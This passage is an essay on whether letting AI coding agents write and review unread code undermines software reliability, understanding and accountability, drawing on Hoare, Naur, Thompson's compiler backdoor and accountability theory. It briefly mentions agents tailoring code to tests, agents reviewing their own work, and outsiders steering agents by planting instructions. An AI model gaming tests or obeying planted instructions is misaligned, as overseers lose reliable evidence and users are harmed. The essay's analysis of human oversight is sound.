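# Does taking people out of AI agent systems cost software its trustworthiness?

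## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as edit files, run programs or release software. In 2025 and 2026, software companies gave agents a growing share of their programming, and some teams stopped reading the code the agents wrote. Machines have also begun to take over the checking. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026).

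Critics think that taking people out removes what made software trustworthy, which was that people understood it and had to answer for it. Defenders reply that human reading of code was always a weak check and that machine checks can do better. The two sides often argue about different things, because "trustworthy" covers several questions. One is reliability, or how rarely the software fails in actual use. Another is understanding, or whether people can explain why a program works as it does and foresee what a change will do. A third is accountability, or who answers for the software when it fails.

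### One change to a payment program

A customer buys a train ticket in a phone app, but the phone loses its signal before the confirmation arrives. The app sends the request again, and the payment program charges the card twice. An engineer who wants to prevent this would usually give each purchase its own identifier and have the program reject a second charge with the same one.

The wish has to become a specification, a statement of what the software must do that someone can check its behaviour against. "Never charge one purchase twice" is a specification, but an incomplete one, because it leaves out how long the program must remember an identifier and what should happen if the first charge failed halfway. Eisele writes in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* (2026) that programming with agents "needs enough specification to make correctness checkable".

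An agent then reads the existing code and edits it. It runs tests, which are small programs that run the software on a specific case and compare the result with the expected one. For example, a test might send the same request twice and count the charges. The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Someone other than the author, or a program in that role, can check the change before anyone merges it, which is called code review. The new version starts handling real cards at the release, which follows the merge.

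With a person in the loop, each step needs human approval. The engineer reads each edit and approves each command, a colleague reads the pull request, and a manager approves the release. Suppose the agent writes a rule that detects repeats by card number and amount and ignores the identifier. The engineer has a chance to notice that a parent who buys two identical tickets for two children would get only one.

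With a person on the loop, the agent works by itself while the engineer watches its edits and test results on a screen and can halt it or withdraw the release. The faulty rule gets through unless the engineer notices something odd.

With people out of the loop, the engineer states the goal, agents write the code and tests and review the change, and the engineer receives it once it has been released. The agents will catch the faulty rule only if one of their tests happens to cover buying two identical tickets. Otherwise, a parent will discover the fault at a station after the release.

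Real companies mix these arrangements. Stripe's *Minions* describes how an engineer at the payments company tags an agent in a chat message and the agent works alone on an isolated machine. The agent gets at most two rounds of automated checks, which draw on more than three million tests. The engineer then looks at the result and asks a colleague to review it. Nobody supervises the agent while it writes, but a person still approves the merge, on code that moves well over $1 trillion a year. The second part of *Minions* describes an agent as a "loop with tools", in which a language model calls a tool, takes in the result and picks the next call. InfoQ (2026) reported that these agents were producing over 1,300 pull requests a week by March 2026.

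"Human in the loop" means little unless one says at which stage the human is involved. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found three meanings in use in March 2025, from prompting a chatbot to auditing its finished work, and quoted the computer scientist Stefano Soatto as saying that "not all humans are trustworthy". The payment industry's security standard, PCI DSS, permits manual review of software changes, automated review or a mixture, according to the copy on the reference site WithPCI. If a company uses manual review, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the change before release.

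### Two loops and six levels

In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), Kief Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, separates a "why" loop from a "how" loop. In the why loop, people turn an idea into working software, see what they got, and revise what they want. The how loop produces the code, tests, tools, and infrastructure used to build that software. Morris expects people to keep running the why loop because they are the ones who want the product, so the dispute is about whether they should leave the how loop. Programmers call leaving it entirely "vibe coding". *Agentic Programming* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, makes the same distinction between vibe coders, who forget that the code exists, and agentic programmers, who let agents write it and then review it, often in detail.

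The loops overlap, though. An agent that chooses how long the payment program stores an identifier also decides part of what customers get, even though the choice seems like a detail of the how loop. If the program stores the identifier for an hour, a customer whose phone reconnects the next morning pays twice.

Morris recommends that engineers work "on the loop". When they dislike the agent's code, they change the harness, the set of specifications, checks and workflow guidance that surrounds the agent, so that its next attempt is better. An engineer "in the loop" would correct the code itself. Working on the loop doesn't necessarily involve supervising the agent in the ordinary sense, because an engineer who improves the harness every Friday may see nothing of what the agent does on Tuesday.

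In January 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a finer scale by adapting the levels of driving automation to programming. Willison (2026) lists the six levels, numbered zero to five, in *The Five Levels*. Phoenix describes what the person does at each level in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Approves everything the AI suggests |
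| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over small separate tasks and reviews them fully |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in a pair with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Stops writing code and reviews it full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Writes specifications, leaves the agents for hours, checks whether tests pass |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications; nobody reads the code |

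A software factory is a production process in which agents write, test and correct software from human specifications. It is called "dark" when nobody reads the code, a term taken from robot factories that run with the lights off. The best-known case is the security-software company StrongDM. Shapiro based the scale on having watched "dozens of companies", according to the opening of his post as quoted in *The Five Levels*, so it reflects an experienced observer's impressions. The scale ranks only human attention, so a level 5 program may fail more or less often than a level 2 program. According to Phoenix, the level belongs to the repository (the stored body of code) and not to the developer or the model, because it depends on the checks around the code.

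### Reliance and trust

Relying on something means acting as if it will work, whatever one believes about it. A ticket clerk may rely on the payment program all day while thinking it is bad. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust is reliance on another's good will. In her example, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They no longer trust, but they still rely on new security guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in profit to keep up precautions.

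The difference shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, by contrast, "can be betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers tended to drop the milder "let down" and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. But "let down" suits software better. A customer whose bank carelessly took a payment twice has a complaint against someone, though "betrayal" would be a strong word for it.

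On Baier's account, customers cannot trust the payment program if it has no good will towards them. They rely on the program, and if they trust anyone, they trust the people behind it to care whether it charges them twice. A critic can argue that once those people stop looking at the code, their good will no longer affects it. A defender can answer that those people show good will just as well by building a thorough set of tests.

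Engineers mostly use "trust" more loosely, to mean a willingness to depend on someone or something, which is warranted when there is good reason for it. Even in this sense, trust is not a single quantity. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code, and the developer can catch it if not. If an agent commits the same patch unread, the severity of a failure matters most, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the software fails in use. The agent's consistency also matters, since it will make the next such decision alone. The paper's framework is conceptual and untested, but the example doesn't need data to show that the same code calls for different evidence depending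 on who reads it.

### Accountability and liability

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, and it may exist without personal fault. A payments company may owe refunds regardless of what its engineers knew. Accountability involves more than payment. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation. Without the possibility of consequences, there is only a "non-committal provision of information".

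A software company might offer several things that do not meet this test. A complete log of the agent's actions provides transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. A button that stops the agent provides control, but Bovens counts accountability as only one form of control, the kind that examines conduct afterwards. A fluent explanation from the agent also fails the test, because the agent has nothing to lose. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) imagines a judge who cannot send a language model to prison but can sentence whoever approved the release.

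But the actor can also be an organisation. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account as a whole, and another is to start with the person at the top. A payments company could answer for its program in either way even if no engineer had read it, but it would find it harder to explain what went wrong. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality". A company in which nobody understands the program may pay promptly for a failure but have little to say about its cause.

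### The argument in steps

Critics rarely state their argument premise by premise, though Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) comes close. The post concedes that agent-written code may well be better than human code, but warns that when it fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, and that the law has no clear answer on who is liable. The full argument is as follows.

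1. Software became trustworthy largely because identifiable people understood it and answered for it.
2. Agents that work without oversight remove that understanding or that answerability.
3. Nothing else supplies what those people gave.

Therefore teams that take people out of the loop trade trust away.

"Trust" in the conclusion has to mean warranted trust. Whether customers are content or alarmed doesn't settle whether the argument is right, since those who never learn how the program was made may go on using it as happily as before.

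Premise 1 is a claim about history, and it depends heavily on the word "largely". Software that worked well for decades although nobody understood it would count against the premise. So would evidence that reliability came from other sources, such as testing and the steady repair of products in use, which figure in the computer scientist Tony Hoare's explanation from the 1990s. The answerability half also looks weak, because vendors have attached nearly identical "as is" disclaimers to software for decades, as Stanford Law School observes. If makers answered for so little, their answerability cannot explain much. But people can also be held answerable outside court. Seemann recalls that colleagues could always point at the person who wrote the code, fairly or not.

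Whether agents remove understanding or answerability (premise 2) depends on what was there before. Engineers who approve every step may do so out of habit because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. If so, the understanding was lost before the engineers were removed. Premise 2 would also be weaker if a team that had never read its code could explain a failure and predict the effects of a repair as well as a team that had. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who helps build a coding tool, argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that people need not read every line, but that each change still needs a person who owns the decision to ship it. Answerability survives if that person can explain the decision and stands to lose by it, but the critics' premise holds if the person only clicks "approve".

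Defenders answer premise 3 by offering substitutes. Holdout scenarios are tests of realistic use, hidden from the agents that write the code so that they cannot tailor it to the tests. A proof checker is a small program that verifies every step of a formal proof, for example a proof that the payment code never charges one identifier twice. Defenders would need to show that unread code fails less often than reviewed code on comparable work, over a period long enough to include rare and expensive failures. They would also have to answer an objection from Stanford Law School that when the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, both may miss the same thing. Even solid evidence of a low failure rate would answer premise 3 only on reliability.

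An example with invented numbers for the payment program shows why. While two engineers read every change, the program mishandles 40 payments in a million, and the engineer who approved a faulty rule can usually identify the affected customers within an hour. The company then stops reading changes and relies on a large set of hidden tests. Errors drop to 10 in a million. Some families then receive one ticket after ordering two. The company compensates them, as it would have before, so its liability is unchanged. A regulator asks why the error happened and whether it will happen again. The engineer on duty asks an agent, gets a plausible account and has no independent way to judge it. The manager who signed the release knows only that the tests passed. Errors have fallen by three quarters, but the company understands the program less and can no longer explain its failures, which is part of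 being accountable for them. The reverse is also possible, where a program breaks every week even though its author understands every line and answers every call.

Seemann runs a similar thought experiment, in which defects are rarer than in any comparable human process but still occur, and separates errors that a company can put right from those it cannot, such as a fatal dose of radiation. For Osmani, how quickly a team can stop reading the work depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. A missing train ticket is easy to put right, unlike a payroll sent to the wrong accounts, and a company cannot tell from an error rate of 10 in a million which kind of failure it will get.

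## Earlier accounts of why software could be trusted

In 1969 Tony Hoare published a method for proving mathematically that a program is correct. By the mid-1990s industry had hardly used such proofs, yet most software worked. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare tried to explain why. He started from a crude estimate that professional programs reach customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate a million-line program contains 1,000 to 10,000 errors, any of which could in principle upset the whole system. But telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, mostly through wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment.

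Deaths are a poor measure of reliability because most software cannot kill anyone, however badly it works. A payment program that charged every customer twice would not add to the death count. Regehr (2012), a computer scientist who returned to Hoare's question sixteen years later, thought the number of deaths was still not hugely larger than ten. One reader of his post disagreed and guessed more than 100 a year, while another wanted to count lost money instead.

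Still, Hoare's puzzle is a good test of the critics' first premise, that software became trustworthy largely because identifiable people understood it and answered for it. If the premise is right, his explanations should mostly involve such people.

### Why programs worked without proof

Hoare put management first, and review was a large part of what he meant by it. The most experienced architects examined every part of a specification and so took on some responsibility for the result. At each later stage, designers and programmers had to explain their reasons to a group of colleagues. If the group was dissatisfied, it could send the work back, and managers knew at once how late the product would be. Hoare called this "amazingly effective" at spreading a culture of reliability. Review needed someone who understood the work and someone who answered for it, usually the same person. It also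 comes close to Bovens' definition of accountability, since colleagues served as the forum and rework was the consequence.

A machine can run a test and compare the result, so testing seems to need neither. But tests cover very few of the things a program might do, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had pointed out that they can reveal errors but never prove there are none. Hoare's answer comes from factory quality control, where testing a product also tests the method that produced it. When a product fails, the factory has to find the cause on the production line as well as fix the product.

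Suppose the payment program passes 500 severe tests the first time it runs. On Hoare's view, this is also evidence about cases that nobody tested, because a team careless enough to get those wrong would probably have failed some of the 500. If the program instead fails 60 tests and an agent patches it until all 500 pass, the final score is the same but gives much less reason to trust the program on untested cases. Hoare saw a related danger when programmers short of time adapt a program to its tests. He recommended writing many more tests than anyone could run and picking some at random at the last minute, which serves the same purpose as holdout scenarios today.

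In the companies Hoare described, the production method consisted largely of people. Programmers who kept missing their testing schedules got less demanding work, and one whose change broke the overnight tests "has an uncomfortable time until it is mended". Testing therefore depended on programmers being accountable to their firm, and on someone who understood enough to trace a failure to its cause. With agents, the production method consists of a model and the harness around it. A team can improve the harness after a failure, as Morris recommends, without reading the software it produces. But if the vendor replaces the model, the production method has changed, and earlier test results are weaker evidence about the next program.

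Debugging depends much less on understanding. Hoare compares software errors to two populations of mosquitoes, a vicious kind that bites immediately and a far more numerous kind that hardly ever bites. Customers use even a general-purpose program in a few stereotyped ways, so the errors that affect them most turn up in the first runs. Once programmers have removed those, reports fall to a low and almost constant rate. A typical error found after that may not occur again for five thousand years. If customers find a hundred such errors a year, the code must contain about half a million of them. Correcting each one as it appeared would take a thousand years to lower the error rate by a fifth. The program works even though nobody can fully understand code with that many unknown errors.

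Somebody has to make the repairs, but that person needs to understand only the part that failed. This gives the defenders of unread code some support. But Hoare noted that the error rate often shoots up again when a new version arrives, so a team whose agents rewrite the program every week may keep meeting vicious errors. The rare errors are also harmless only in normal use. Attackers look for paths that ordinary customers never take, and Regehr thought security had become software's great weakness since Hoare wrote.

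Over-engineering makes up for a lack of understanding. A civil engineer builds a beam at least twice as strong as the calculations require. Programmers do something similar when they check for a case they believe can never arise, or ignore implausible messages from other parts of the system. They also copy old code and change the copy, because they cannot tell what else depends on the original. Hoare reports that programs which looked for suspicious records and reset them to safe values lengthened the time between one system's crashes from hours to months. None of these practices requires anyone to answer for the result. They suit some software better than others, though. Hoare remarks that nobody notices an occasional loss of data in a telephone exchange but that it would be unacceptable in air traffic control. In the payment program, a reset might erase the only record of a charge.

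The remaining explanation is programming method. By 1996 most programmers had given up unrestricted jumps from one place in the code to another, which made programs easier to follow. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the machine, checked that no variable took a value of the wrong type. Languages also let programmers hide the inner workings of one part from the rest. These methods came from people who understood programming in general, many of whom never saw the programs that benefited. Regehr would rank modularity, the division of a system into parts with clear interfaces, first because it makes the total size of a system almost irrelevant to most developers. So good method partly meant letting people work without understanding most of the system. Agents use the same languages and compilers and get the same benefits, provided they keep the parts separate.

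### Who has to believe a proof

The review meetings Hoare described worked by persuading colleagues. Seventeen years earlier, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematics works the same way, and that formal proofs about programs would fail because they could not persuade anyone.

A mathematician with a new proof first explains it to colleagues. If they find it believable, the mathematician circulates a draft, referees examine it and a journal publishes it. Readers put the argument in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and each success adds some confidence. This process also finds mistakes. One published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about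 the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error. Opinion shifted only when a third group reached the American result with a different proof.

De Millo and colleagues thought a program verification, meaning a formal proof that a program meets its specification, could never enter this process. The verification of even a small program might take dozens of pages of shallow symbol manipulation, and they wrote that "nobody is ever going to read it". Real programs also change all the time, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof would still hold after a single line changed.

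Two of their objections would apply even to a perfect automatic verifier. The first is that people's wants are informal and programs are formal, so at some point someone has to take an informal step from one to the other that no proof covers. For example, a proof that the payment program never charges a stored identifier twice does not show that an hour is long enough to store it. The second is that agreement between a program and its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, rather than adjusting each to fit the other. Stanford Law School's worry about a model judging code from the same kind of model is a modern version of this second objection.

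They also feared overconfidence. Designers build redundancy into a structure they do not fully understand, and tend to remove it once they believe they have proved the structure right. When the structure does fail, the failure is massive, which the three authors call the "Titanic effect". In Hoare's terms, designers who believe in proof could remove the over-engineering that had kept a program running.

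*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Lamport, Maurer and others, 1979) collects the letters that followed. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport did not think that the correctness of a theorem should be "decided by a general election". He considered a program that works on a few test cases but comes with no argument for its correctness to be only a conjecture. He wanted the Association for Computing Machinery, which published programs in its journal, to require programmers to convince readers that their programs were correct, as mathematicians have to convince one another. In a later note on *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had meant the letter as a plea to change the journal's policy on publishing programs, but the journal had printed it as a rebuttal of the original paper. He thought the paper had made excellent observations but had attacked a view held only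 by the most naive supporters of verification. His standard still depends on a human reader finding the argument convincing, so it is closer to the paper's position than the label "rebuttal" suggests.

W. D. Maurer, another correspondent, wanted to do without that reader. Maurer wrote that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces and "one simply trusts the compiler", and that people could come to trust automatic verifiers in the same way. Maurer also distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what users wanted, and accepted that only the first can be proved. The comparison with compilers suits a proof checker better than an agent. A compiler translates a program whose meaning the programming language has already fixed, whereas an agent told never to charge one purchase twice has to fill in what the instruction leaves out.

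People have verified real systems, despite the prediction that nobody ever would. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) point to verified hardware components, optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. They accept that proof is a social activity but think formal verification can support it. One of their examples is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relied on a large amount of computation. After three years the referees believed it but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales began a project to have a computer check it formally.

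As a compromise, Vardi argues in *Program Verification* that proofs need a social process, but that a proof assistant built on a small logical core can confine that process to the core. People who have examined the core carefully don't have to read every proof it accepts. They still have to read the specification, because the core cannot check whether the specification describes the right thing.

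Lipton (2019) recalled in *A Polemical Overreach?* that a colleague of the editor reprinting the paper had complained of its "polemical overreach". The surviving authors have not changed their minds. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) describes an online debate in which De Millo, Lipton and the moderator agreed that the paper's points still held.

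The analogy that De Millo and colleagues drew in 1979 between programs and proofs matters more now than it did then. They compared a specification to a theorem and the program to its proof. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing its proof. If nobody reads the code, programmers cannot come to trust a program this way, and their confidence has to come from watching it run. De Millo and colleagues would not have dismissed such confidence. They mention Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a numerical method that programmers used for years because it clearly beat the ordinary version, long before anyone could show why.

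### Trusting the people behind the code

A team that reads every line of a program's source code may still miss a Trojan horse, a hidden function that the program's users would not want. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He asked how far one should trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horse. His attack works because programmers read source code, while the computer runs what the compiler produces from it.

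Colyer (2016), in *Reflections on trusting trust*, retells the lecture stage by stage. It begins with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Thompson then observes that the C compiler is written in C, so programmers use the old compiler to build the new one. A compiler can therefore hold information that its source no longer contains. For example, a programmer has to write the number that stands for a special character into the source once. After that version is compiled, the source can name the character instead, because the existing compiler already contains the number.

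The attack combines these two ideas:

1. Thompson changes the compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and miscompiles it. The resulting login program accepts each user's real password and also one that Thompson knows. LeFebvre (1985), in *Trojan horses*, quotes his description of this step.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see the change. Thompson therefore adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiles itself.
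3. He compiles this version once, installs it as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source.
4. From then on, the source is clean. But whoever compiles it has to use the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. As the wiki page *The Ken Thompson Hack* explains, the source contains no evidence of the attack.

Thompson's moral, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), is that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". No amount of checking the source code would help, and the same trick could work in other tools or in the hardware. Since nobody creates all the software they use, people have to trust those who wrote it, and Thompson suggests at the start of the lecture that this trust may matter more than any statement about the program. It is trust in something like Baier's sense, because it depends on whether the programmers mean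 well.

According to thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack internally. Someone in another department caught it by noticing that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, rather than by reading the source. They rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, which removed the trap by accident.

A reader's note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a technical countermeasure that uses a second compiler of independent origin. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no trap, the final output should match it bit for bit. Someone still has to trust the second compiler, but only to be free of the same trap, so good will is not the only defence against the attack Thompson described. His argument still counts against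 the idea that reading source code was ever enough, and it raises the question of whom to trust when a model wrote the code. The people who trained the model are plausible candidates, though they may never have heard of the program.

The habit of trusting software because people had read it became part of formal standards. In *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans*, Adam and Spedding (2007) studied a military aircraft company that was developing software for flight systems. A tool generated the code automatically from a high-level design, which was cheaper and quicker than ordinary programming and avoided human slips. But the quality standards required people to walk through the code and inspect it, which was impossible with the generated code. The developers never reconciled the tool with the standards. In the chapter version of the study, Adam writes that this was not a failure in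 the traditional sense, since the problem lay in procedures that did not fit together.

The case is good evidence that the standards were written on the assumption that a person would read the code, but it does not show that the generated code was less safe. The standards may have protected pilots, or may only have recorded how engineers worked before such tools existed. The payment industry's standard, by contrast, now accepts automated review.

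### Theories in programmers' heads

Reading code may also be less important than having written it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main result of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

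Having a theory of a program means knowing how each part relates to the world, why it is as it is, and how to fit in a new demand. An engineer with a theory of the payment program knows that it stores identifiers for a day because phones sometimes reconnect the next morning. When the company starts to sell season tickets, she can see that a monthly renewal resembles a repeated charge but is a new purchase. Naur thought no documentation could fully convey this knowledge, because it depends on seeing which situations are alike, and nobody can reduce that to rules.

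His main example is a compiler. Group A wrote it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of group B's most important proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The proposals were patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible but additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

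Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. His view is therefore mainly about change, and it allows for a reliable program that nobody understands. He considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone and advises new teams to rewrite the program from scratch. He also argues that if the theory exists only in programmers' minds, a company cannot treat them as replaceable parts and should give them the standing and responsibility of engineers or lawyers.

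Many programmers now cite Naur's essay against AI agents, arguing that agents have no theories and keep people from forming any. The software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts Naur's view but rejects this use of it. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he concedes that developers who use agents end up with a less detailed picture of their system, but argues that their picture was always incomplete. A programmer who knew every line of an application might know little about the libraries it used or the operating system it ran on.

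Goedecke also thinks agents build theories, at least local ones. They make changes that work, and their logs show them forming, testing and revising hypotheses about a system. He often races one or more agents to find the cause of a fault, and sometimes they find it first. He doubts that anything could debug a million lines of code without a theory of it.

Naur's argument does not show that a machine cannot have a theory of a program. He compared the similarities a programmer has to recognise to those between faces or tunes, which nobody can put into explicit criteria. But machines now learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. Whether an agent explains a program as well as someone in group A has to be tested by experiment.

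Memory is a more practical difficulty. Goedecke observes that agents cannot retain what they learn about a program, so they have to start again each time with only some help from documentation. In Naur's terms, an agent is always like a new team that has inherited a dead program. It may rebuild enough of the theory to fix one fault and then lose it before the next. Over many changes, this could cause the kind of decay Naur saw in the compiler, even if every change passed its tests.

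Goedecke's account of his own work also offers less support for removing people than his general argument might suggest. He runs two or three agents at once and rejects about 80% of their output at a glance because it does not match his understanding of the system. He checks the rest carefully, and about half of it, or roughly 10% of the total, ends up in a pull request. These are one engineer's estimates, and some of the rejected work might have run well. But by his account, he still uses his own theory of the program to decide what goes into it.

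### Partial understanding that someone owns

If understanding was always partial, the critics cannot simply ask companies to restore it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, makes the same point about security: there was never a time when defenders understood their systems completely. A large system is too much for any one person, and Dykstra, a security researcher, cites Thompson's compiler as proof that attackers can exploit what nobody inspects. What an organisation can do is make its partial understanding accountable, which takes six conditions. In the payment program they might look like this:

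| Condition | What the payments company would need |
|---|---|
| Limited scope and stated assumptions | "The program never charges one identifier twice within a day", assuming that the app creates one identifier per purchase |
| Evidence open to inspection | Test results and records that someone can examine without relying on the agent's own summary |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person or role that accepts the evidence and the remaining uncertainty |
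| Visible unknowns | A note that nobody has tested purchases of several identical tickets |
| Ability to act | An engineer on duty who can withdraw the release |
| Maintenance over time | A fresh check whenever the app, the program or the model changes |

This list doesn't require anyone to read all the code, so a defender could accept it and still run a software factory. But a company that knows only that the tests passed would not meet several of its conditions, and neither would a manager who approves a release without being able to say what remains untested.

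Dykstra also answers Goedecke's point that people always relied on things they did not understand. A colleague can be questioned and disciplined, works at a pace that reviewers can follow, and will often admit to being unsure. When an agent approves work, nobody is responsible for it unless the organisation has made someone responsible. Agents can produce more than reviewers can keep up with, and they sound equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. Outsiders can also steer agents by planting instructions in the material they read. Organisations took centuries to develop ways of dealing with unreliable people, and Dykstra thinks they need to develop something similar for agents.

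Dykstra proposes that an agent that writes a change should not also control the tests, records and approval rules others use to judge it, which is similar to the 1979 demand for independent specifications. For the same reason, a second model with the same instructions and data adds little independence. He also proposes measuring whether people can trace each claim to its evidence and to a responsible person, and how quickly an organisation notices that a change has made old evidence worthless. He illustrates the idea with a coding agent, a network-defence agent and an update to an insulin pump system, but these are examples, not trials. Whether companies that meet the six conditions have fewer failures, or explain them better, remains to be tested.

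### How much the older arguments prove

Thompson needed only one working attack to show that clean source code can produce a compromised program. Likewise, one verified compiler was enough to refute the claim that nobody could verify a real system. Premise 1 is harder to settle because it concerns how much people contributed, and a few striking cases are not enough to measure that.

These writers relied mostly on experience. Hoare drew on the judgement of programmers and managers at companies such as IBM. He did not say how much each of his explanations mattered, called his idea that there are two populations of errors a conjecture, and suggested that researchers trace a sample of errors to their causes. De Millo and colleagues told their critics that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ordinary testing, and they discounted the testimony of people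 who practised verification. But they had no measurements to show that social processes make programs reliable. Naur complained that nobody had properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but he based his own view on two cases.

These texts don't fully support premise 1 as a claim about reliability. Hoare gives review a leading place, but he also describes programs that worked because customers exposed the errors that mattered and because programmers had added protection against what they did not understand. None of these authors compared similar programs with and without human review, as researchers later tried to do by studying code repositories. In these accounts, programmers answered mainly to colleagues and managers, and customers and courts hardly appear.

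The premise is more convincing when software has to be changed. Naur's compiler still had its original structure after ten years, but programmers without the theory had made that structure useless. A company could run its payment program for years without anyone who understands it, and notice the problem only when the card networks change their rules and someone has to update the program.

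## Ethical and legal arguments for keeping someone answerable

Programmers who think a person should answer for what an agent does like to quote a slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training course. According to the slide, "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The date and the link to IBM depend on one person's account. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet. Someone reportedly found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched several times without finding a copy, but that may mean little, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

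The slide's origin doesn't affect whether its argument is sound. The argument depends on the assumption that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, but organisations routinely separate the two. A minister answers for a clerk's mistake, and a manager can answer for letting a program decide which refunds to pay. The slide therefore supports requiring some person to answer for a computer's decisions, but not requiring a person to make them.

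### Four barriers and a radiation machine

In the mid-1990s, long before agents wrote code, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thought that people were failing to answer for computers, and she described four barriers to accountability. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains them. One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes. Another is that people treat bugs as a fact of nature and excuse them because there is no clear standard for when a programmer has been negligent. A third is that people blame the computer, since it does a job that a responsible person used to do and is often the immediate cause of the harm. The last is ownership without liability, in which companies claim full property rights in their software but refuse responsibility for what it does.

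Nissenbaum was partly concerned with reliability. She called accountability "a powerful tool for bringing about better practices" and expected better systems to follow. The standard case for testing her view is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a beam of electrons or turn the beam into X-rays. X-rays needed a beam current about 100 times greater, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the current and the turntable did not match, the patient could get an enormous dose. Earlier models had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but AECL left much of the job to software in this model. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe six massive overdoses between June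 1985 and January 1987. Accounts differ on how many patients died. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* gives six deaths, while the encyclopedia reports that the overdoses contributed to three. The lower figure fits better with Leveson and Turner, who report both deaths and serious injuries.

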